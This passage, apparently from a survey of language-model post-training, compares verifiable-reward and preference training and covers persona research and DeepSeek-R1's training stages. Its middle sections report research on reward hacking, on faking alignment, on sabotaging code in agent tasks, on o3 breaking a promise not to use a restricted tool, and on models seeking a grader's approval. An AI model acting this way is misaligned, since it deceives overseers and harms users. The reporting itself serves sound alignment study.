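| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. When a trained model could solve a problem, its base model could usually solve it too, given up to about a thousand attempts. On this evidence, RLVR mostly made rare successes common, and the models lost some unusual approaches. Preference tuning reduces the variety of answers by the same kind of reweighting.

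Very large values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is, though. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the successful answers to guard against lucky guesses, but there are too many to read them all. The results also depend on the range of k tested. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which the researchers interpret as an expansion of what the model can do. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' results, because the base models in their study often needed many more than 32 attempts to match the models trained with reinforcement learning.

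Another sign of elicitation is how little material RLVR needs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already specialised in mathematics, on just eight problems. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off. At the same point in training, a run with 2,048 problems did no better on average. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 10.8 points from eight problems and quickly memorised them. After more pretraining on mathematics, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did.

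### Problems the starting model never solves

A model learns nothing from RLVR about a problem if all its attempts fail, so developers often remove such problems in advance. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weakness as critical. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, and they left small models out of their tests on graph puzzles because these models never succeeded.

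Whether a model seems never to solve a problem depends on how many attempts the developer can run. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 512. Training on easier problems can also make a harder one solvable, because the two may share steps.

The main evidence that RLVR can add capabilities that the starting model lacks is NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long training. Its trained model consistently beat the starting model, including on tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had, though the published curves stop at 256 attempts. The starting model had also already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison isn't with a true base model.

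Critics accept that the trained model solved more problems but question whether it learned anything new. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the starting model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would solve the puzzle once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare for any experiment to detect. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the puzzle 36% of the time. Training has only elicited steps the model could already take, but by any practical test the model has gained the capability to solve the whole puzzle. Pass@k can't settle the argument for long tasks, because both sides predict the same curves.

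RLVR sometimes adds very little. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses why another model's training failed. Fine-tuning on 1,200 example solutions brought the score on the harder tasks to 0.785. In a pilot, 15 steps of reinforcement learning from the base model raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning added 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, which could be chance, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model mostly repeated the same mistake on every attempt, so comparing its attempts gave little to learn from. These were short runs on one synthetic test, but they show that a demonstration can teach what a model would be unlikely to discover by itself.

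In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, fine-tuning on demonstrations of mathematics solutions lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

### The value of an elicited gain

Some writers conclude that reinforcement learning of either kind adds little compared with pretraining. One argument measures how far each stage narrows down the possible answers. Suppose random text has a one in 2³⁰⁰ chance of being a correct solution, pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. Pretraining then supplies about 290 bits of the improvement and RLVR about 10. Supporters add that reasoning models still think mostly in readable language, as one would expect if they had learned to reason from human text.

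Neither point measures how useful the training is. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is nearly useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Even with a perfect checker, the user would need an average of about 1,000 attempts per solution, compared with 1.1 after training. Readable reasoning isn't strong evidence either, because training could greatly improve how a model chooses what to try next without changing the language it uses.

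A second argument is that most of RLVR's gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI's test data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model from early 2025, allow a rough estimate of how much, assuming the model was trained from one close to the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares the two models at the same answer length, then adds the effect of letting the newer one reason for longer. Gains are in percentage points.

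| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 |

On the hardest MATH problems, the longest answers took up to 30 times as many tokens, and the user pays for them every time, which wouldn't be so if the model had simply become better. But the older model couldn't have gained 28 points just by writing more. Training taught or brought out the ability to use a long answer well, by checking steps and dropping bad approaches. The estimate therefore shows that users bear the cost of the gain, but not how much of the gain to credit to training.

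Most of the experiments on elicitation used small models and short training runs by the standards of leading labs, so their results don't establish an upper limit on what much longer training of larger models can achieve.

### The same training with either reward

Even if both methods mainly elicit capability the model already has, RLVR might elicit much more of it than RLHF. Comparing published models can't test this, because RLHF and RLVR usually differ in their prompts as well as their rewards. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied prompts and rewards separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts that were either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either an answer checker or a Skywork reward model, which had learned from preference data and was not given a reference answer.

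| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–26 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training with a reward model improved the model's mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. It fell behind mainly on AIME, the hardest of these tests. The gain on MATH-500 came mostly from better reasoning. Answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while answers with correct reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of attempts per problem up to 32.

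This is the most direct evidence against the idea that preference tuning changes only style and persona, but it has two weaknesses. Skywork's developers used AI models as well as people to curate the preference data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement. The reward may also have mattered less than it seems. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved reasoning as much as correct ones, and the mathematics gain that Fan and colleagues found similarly came from an untrained scoring layer. Some of the gain may come from almost any reinforcement learning on a base model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions properly.

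The mathematics score improved with little data, which supports the reading that training elicited an ability the model already had. With 1,000 chat prompts, the MATH-500 score had already reached 76.4, and going to 5,000 added less than three points. Over the same range, the chat score rose from 34.8 to 61.2. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the extra prompts may not be the only reason for the later gains.

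The choice of reward made a much larger difference on chat than on mathematics. Training with checkers left AlpacaEval scores at 35.1 or below, even when the questions covered many subjects. Training with the reward model worked better the more open-ended the prompts were. An AI model judged these chat answers, and a second judge, Gemini, gave lower scores but ranked the results in the same order. The reward model's advantage also remained on another chat test after correcting for length and formatting.

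Yin and colleagues then used both rewards in turn. Training on mathematics with the checker first and on chat with the reward model second gave 83.2 on MATH-500, higher than either stage alone, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the opposite order, MATH-500 reached 80.4, while AlpacaEval fell from 61.2 after the chat stage to 52.2 after the mathematics stage. Two stages also meant twice as much training, so combining the rewards doesn't fully explain the higher mathematics score. All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none used extended reasoning, where developers use checkable rewards most heavily.

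## Experiments on persona and values: how far training carries over

Comparisons of chat answers can't cover most of what a language model now does. Suppose they teach a model to admit its mistakes in conversation. The same model may later work alone for hours on a code repository and face a test that keeps failing, a situation none of the comparisons covered. If the honesty carries over to that setting and survives long training on checkable answers (RLVR), a small amount of human feedback has a large effect, but otherwise the feedback mainly shapes how the model talks.

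Few experiments use human comparisons to test how far training carries over. Most use AI feedback, written documents or changes to the network's internal activity, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one reason to expect broad effects from little training. A base model has to predict what a rude forum poster, a careful doctor or a fictional robot would write next, so it learns to imitate all of them. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which the model plays when it talks to users. On this view, each answer the model is trained on is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

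A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the base model gives a 1% chance that the Assistant is scrupulously honest, and each of ten training answers is twice as likely to come from a scrupulously honest character as from any other. The odds double ten times, from 1:99 to about 10:1, and the probability rises to 91%. Ten answers on one subject would then affect the model's honesty on every subject. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, consider this version somewhat too strong, but it shows why selecting a character could take far less data than teaching one.

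Language models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people. According to the persona model, this happens because someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more plausible. Training on the same code no longer had this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. Changing the requests in this way is called inoculation prompting.

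The Assistant's preferences also appear when the model writes the user's side of a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude tends to like, and a script for poisoning a city's water. In Claude's continuations, the flip selected the dice problem 88% of the time and the poisoning script 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result about an even chance, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues say several theories could explain this, including that the network as a whole has acquired the Assistant's preferences.

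### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Stronger evidence comes from the network's internal activity. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. An AI model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researchers subtract the average activations:

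$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The direction therefore affects behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

Training a model on data that brings out a trait shifts its activations in the same direction as prompting it to show that trait. Marks and colleagues see this as a sign that training selects a character the model could already play. Such directions also break down into smaller patterns that are active on pretraining text. The direction for "evil", for example, includes patterns for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation.

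In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for more than 275 roles, such as engineer, bard and trickster, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. According to Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, this direction mostly measured how closely a role resembled the default Assistant. Engineers and analysts were near the Assistant's end, and bards and tricksters were near the other. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore seems to have selected a kind of character that the base models already represented.

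The Assistant can also leave that region in the middle of a conversation. In one test, a simulated user in distress talked to a model for many turns. By the sixteenth, the user was asking to be alone with the model forever, and the model replied that it wanted to be the user's "only connection". Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by setting a minimum, τ, for the model's position on the axis, p. Whenever p is below τ, the system adds τ − p along the axis, and otherwise it changes nothing. If τ is 5 and p is 3, it adds 2. This method reduced capability only slightly and needed no retraining. Post-training had given the model a default character, but the model didn't keep that character throughout a long emotional conversation without further intervention.

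Marks and colleagues warn that evidence from these methods may exaggerate how much a model reuses from pretraining, because reused patterns may be easier to interpret than patterns learned later. Other studies have found patterns specific to post-trained models, some of them related to refusals. In one study, these patterns made up less than 1% of the total, but they could still have a large effect on behaviour.

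None of these experiments compares a model before and after training on human preferences alone. They make it plausible that a small amount of RLHF could select a character that affects the model's behavior in many situations, but they don't measure how much human feedback that takes.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers also shape personas directly, in a process called character training. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who worked on it, describing the process as a variant of Constitutional AI "without any human data". She wrote descriptions of traits, and the model generated relevant user questions, answered them and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted each trait. Human judgement still mattered, but it came from a few researchers, who chose the traits and closely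 checked how each one affected the model, rather than from thousands of paid comparisons.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, presents a public version of the method. The team trained three small open models to adopt 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. For each character, they wrote a list of first-person statements about its traits. A stronger model answered requests in that character, and the team used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer these answers to its own usual ones. The smaller model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, and the team used this text for SFT.

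The team offered the model pairs of traits and told it to adopt one while answering an ordinary request, without saying which it had chosen. An AI judge then guessed the choice from the answer. Repeating this with many pairs produced a ranking of the traits the model preferred. The team used this method because asking a model to describe its own personality would mostly test whether it had memorised the list. Character training changed the ranking broadly, including for traits the list didn't mention.

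When users told the model to stop playing a role, the trained characters also held up better than personas set by written instructions or by steering the activations. Scores on common capability tests hardly changed. Lambert illustrates the result with several versions of Llama 3.1 8B answering "Where can I buy steroids?" Each refuses in its own manner, so in this example the persona changes without affecting one kind of value, the decision to refuse.

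This is good evidence that AI feedback can give a small model a persona that resists hostile prompts. Further training is a much harder test, though, because RLVR, unlike a prompt, changes the network's weights over thousands of steps.

### Good conduct in chat, bad conduct in agent tasks

The clearest failure of transfer involves RLHF. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model, through invented documents or a prompt, about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training, and try to sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent.

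The researchers then applied RLHF for safety, using ordinary chat requests. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

This result probably reflects the narrow range of requests used in RLHF rather than an inability of RLHF to change agent behaviour, because a more varied set of requests did reduce the misbehaviour. Preventing the cheating also reduced it, as did inoculation prompting, which presented cheating as acceptable during training. More varied requests need people (or AI judges) who can assess a long agent session, which takes much more time than comparing two chat answers. Scarce human judgement could therefore limit how far RLHF carries over, even when there are plenty of chat comparisons.

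The experiment tests whether RLHF can repair a model after harmful reinforcement learning, not whether a good persona would have survived that training if RLHF had come first. Training called RLHF may also include AI judgements, since Anthropic was already combining human and AI comparisons in 2022.

Lindsey (2026) gives a more general warning in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of his Anthropic team's current work. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is judging from experience at one company rather than reporting the result of a single experiment. Lindsey also co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, and he doesn't think that the existence of an Assistant character makes broad transfer automatic.

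### Teaching reasons and giving advice

Other training has carried over well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on several kinds of data and checked whether their conduct improved in tests of agentic misalignment. These tests put an AI agent in a fictional situation where it can do something harmful to pursue its task or protect itself.

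In one dataset, a person faced a difficult ethical choice and Claude learned to give good advice about it. In the test, Claude faced the dilemma itself and had to act. Training on advice cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although giving advice and acting as an agent look quite different. Training Claude directly on situations like those in the test improved its score there but not on separate audits of its behaviour, so the model had learned something closer to the right answers for that test than to better behaviour in general.

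Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. The persona selection model predicts such effects, because a description or a story can be evidence about the Assistant's character, just as an example answer can. A related project, *Model Spec Midtraining*, taught models the content of their specification before alignment training and found that this improved how the later training generalised.

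These gains, none of which came from human comparisons, suggest that the content of the training matters more than its amount, and that training on explanations of good conduct can improve behaviour in situations where training on examples does not. A preference label doesn't explain why a person preferred one answer, so the model has to infer the reason.

AI agents can also find training that transfers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each trial trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers,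 who each had up to eight hours.

So a shortage of human researchers may not hold back alignment training much longer for failures that have a good public test. But the agents had benchmarks to improve against, and people had to decide what those benchmarks should count as deception or sycophancy. Transfer to a larger model or another test is also weak evidence that an improvement would last through a long RLVR run.

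### Whose preferences a model follows

Long reinforcement learning may change a model's motives while its behaviour still looks good. If a grader (whatever process scores the model's output) rewards honest answers, a model that values honesty and a model that only wants to please the grader will both answer honestly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

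Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed those beliefs by training copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

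The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model told only about the grader might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and followed the grader's preference for their sake. Stating the preferences in the prompt instead would have been less reliable, because capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

The team applied this to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, before any safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

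| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The 87% rate is close to the late model's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour. The late model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

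The same trend appeared in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law more often as training went on. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

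To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It also picked out models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a shorter account of the study, gives the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style as 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

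These results come from models at unusual stages or with unusual training. The o3 versions had no safety training, and most of the tests involved code, where grading is often easy to see. The finished model gpt-oss-120b also tended to favour the grader, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. The study was a training-course project, and Olmo's RLVR run was probably much smaller than o3's, but the result still shows that RLVR doesn't always make a model measurably more reward-seeking.

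A model can also notice that it is being graded without behaving harmfully as a result. Anthropic sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, and found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of them. In the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suppressing such signs mostly changed style and presentation and did not markedly increase misconduct. The change in o3 is more worrying because it involved breaking an explicit promise.

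### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

When a model learns something too narrowly, developers usually make its training more varied. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, this helped the effects of RLHF carry over to agent tasks, but in capability training it may also encourage models to try to find out what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, as trying to find out what the grader rewards does.

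To see why, suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. The general strategy gets practice on every task, so its weight grows by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, over the whole run. With n kinds of task, each habit gets only 1/n of the practice, so its weight grows by a factor of e^(8/n).

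| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | More likely strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 times | Habit, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 55 times | Habit, by 18 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 times | Working out the grader, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.1 times | Working out the grader, by 2.8 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. The illustration assumes that practice with the general strategy on one task carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training. It also leaves out another general strategy, doing what the user actually wants, which would benefit equally from variety if the grader rewards it.

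*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a more developed toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. When the starting frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is close to a straight line. The post derives this from the toy model alone, so it is only a hypothesis about real models.

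A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the rule. Let z be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. Since the probabilities still have to add up to one, w averages 1, and

$$\text{change in the share of answers with the trait} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

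Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader. If training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the share rises to 55%. It rises by the same amount whether mentioning the grader helped the model solve the problem or merely tended to occur alongside good reasoning. Likewise, in RLHF, a trait that often accompanies the answers people prefer will spread even if nobody noticed it.

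*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation during 20 steps of RLVR on grade-school mathematics. The researchers tracked 15 patterns in one layer's activations and trained only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same patterns. The equation accurately accounted for how common the patterns became. Some changes levelled off early while the model's accuracy kept improving. Because the patterns had no labels, the experiment supports the equation but doesn't show that mathematics training changes a persona.

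### An inherited character or an overridden one

Some of this evidence suggests that persona training sets the character that RLVR inherits. A checker tests only whether the answer is right, so it can't distinguish a model that solved the problem to help the user from one that did it for the score. If both succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favour replacing the first with the second. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that strategies a model tries early get rewarded and then tried more often, so its starting tendencies can determine which solution it settles on. Marks and colleagues add that the persona selection model didn't seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

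The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning overrides the character. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that weak reinforcement learning may look like choosing between personas, but that strong reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful to how it reached its answer. A model that was only choosing among human characters should keep reasoning in a broadly human way. Marks and colleagues also note that networks have learned superhuman Go and chess through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. However, a language model has ready-made characters to reuse, which those networks lacked. Marks and colleagues think much larger training runs could weaken the persona's role, but they are unsure whether this will happen.

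The formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty shows how both could be right. Suppose that after persona training a model tries to help the user in 90% of its answers and tries to satisfy the grader in 10%. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the shares don't change and the model keeps its character. If a flawed checker gives grader-focused answers 0.1 more reward and β is 0.05, the weight of those answers is multiplied by e², and their share rises to 45%. With an advantage of 0.3, it rises to 98%. Whether a persona survives may therefore depend less on how long RLVR runs than on whether dropping the persona earns more reward, though a longer run gives the model more chances to find the higher-reward answers.

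The outcome may also differ between settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model fits this description, since it was well behaved in chat and harmful as an agent. Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen's view fits too. According to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he thinks current models mostly seek reward rather than secretly pursue lasting goals of their own, though a model with such a goal could look exactly the same.

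How much any of this implies for RLHF depends on what trained the models.

| Experiment | What changed the model | Direct evidence about human comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Vectors* and *The Assistant Axis* | Prompts, training data and edits to activations | No |
| *Open Character Training* | An AI model's answers and the trained model's own writing | No |
| *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* | Reinforcement learning on code, then RLHF | Partly, through the RLHF stage |
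| *Teaching Claude Why* | Advice, documents and stories | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Training designed by AI agents | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, then invented documents | No |

None of these experiments was a direct test. A direct test would train copies of one model on different sets of human comparisons, put them all through the same long RLVR run, and then compare how they behave in chat and in agent tasks.

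## Developers' reports: how post-training work is divided

Developers have to decide how much of each kind of training to use, even without a direct test of whether a persona survives RLVR, and some publish their choices. DeepSeek also published test scores for R1 after each training stage, which give a rough idea of what each stage changed.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, the model that learned from checkable rewards alone and mixed English with Chinese. It then returned to the same base model and built R1 in four stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek values the total at $294,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate.

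R1's training started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand examples of reasoning, which produced a model DeepSeek calls Dev1. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose the first person because users find it more engaging, but warned that it may also lead them to trust the model too much. This part of R1's persona therefore came from a modest amount of human editing, before DeepSeek used any preference rewards.

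DeepSeek then trained Dev1 on mathematics, code, science and logic with checkable rewards, producing Dev2. To stop the model switching languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the right language. This reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

DeepSeek then went back to the original base model and used SFT to train it on about 800,000 examples, producing Dev3. About 600,000 of these were reasoning solutions that DeepSeek sampled from Dev2 and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Because Dev3 started from the base model, it inherited what Dev2 had learned only through the answers Dev2 had written.

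Finally, 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1. Training used checkable rewards throughout and added preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, not by people. It dropped pairs that were too close to call, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This reward model scored only the final answer, which constrained the reasoning as little as possible. A separate safety reward model, trained on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the answer.

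### What each stage changed

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning training) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (mixed training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
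| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the easiest to interpret, because it involved no preference rewards. The AIME score rose by 15 points. The ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2 while the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, so reasoning training had no consistent effect on chat.

The last stage looks like the reverse. AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME rose only from 78.1 to 79.8, about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. But this stage also included reasoning training, using only checkable rewards for the first 1,300 steps and both checkable and preference rewards for the last 400. The scores therefore don't establish that preference rewards improve chat and leave reasoning unchanged.

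The Codeforces rating rose from 1746 for Dev3 to 2029 for R1, a larger gain than in any other stage. If these ratings work like chess ratings, R1 would beat Dev3 about 84% of the time. DeepSeek describes the stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal, which seems to understate the Codeforces gain. Preference rewards are unlikely to have caused that gain, since DeepSeek also plots a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while Codeforces performance fell.

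The checkable rewards may also have raised the chat scores, though probably not by much. The AlpacaEval score rose 5.7 points with reasoning training between Dev1 and Dev2. If reasoning training added the same amount in the last stage, about 20 of that stage's 25.5 points would be due to the preference rewards and the ordinary chat requests that came with them. Scores from step 1,300 would show the actual split, but the stage table doesn't include them.

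The size of the chat gain is also uncertain. AI models judged both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the 66,000 pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 trained towards a marking standard close to that test's. Human votes offer some support for a gain. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place in Chatbot Arena with models from OpenAI and Google, after the site corrected for style, but voters were comparing R1 with other companies' models, not with Dev3.

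### Where preference tuning goes

Before reasoning models, preference tuning was usually the last stage of post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), and collected new human comparisons for each round. Later that year, Tülu 3's developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO and used GPT-4o in place of most human judges.

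The Allen Institute for AI kept Tülu 3's order for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, but did without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the preferred answer in each pair came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, an application of delta learning. Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, which they saw as a way to match human values, but the Olmo team wanted it to improve capability. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 with RLVR added, 72.7 with DPO, and 74.1 with both. These are single runs, but preference tuning seems to have given RLVR a better starting point.

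In 2026, several developers moved preference rewards to the end of post-training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. The last stage was RLHF, which used no new human labels. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also ended with RLHF. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages devoted almost entirely to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, followed by a final stage for chat, style and instruction following.

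| Model | Order of training after the base model | Source of the preference signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO, six times | New human comparisons each round |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Mainly GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RLVR, SFT, RLVR with preference rewards at the end | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | The larger model's answer wins |
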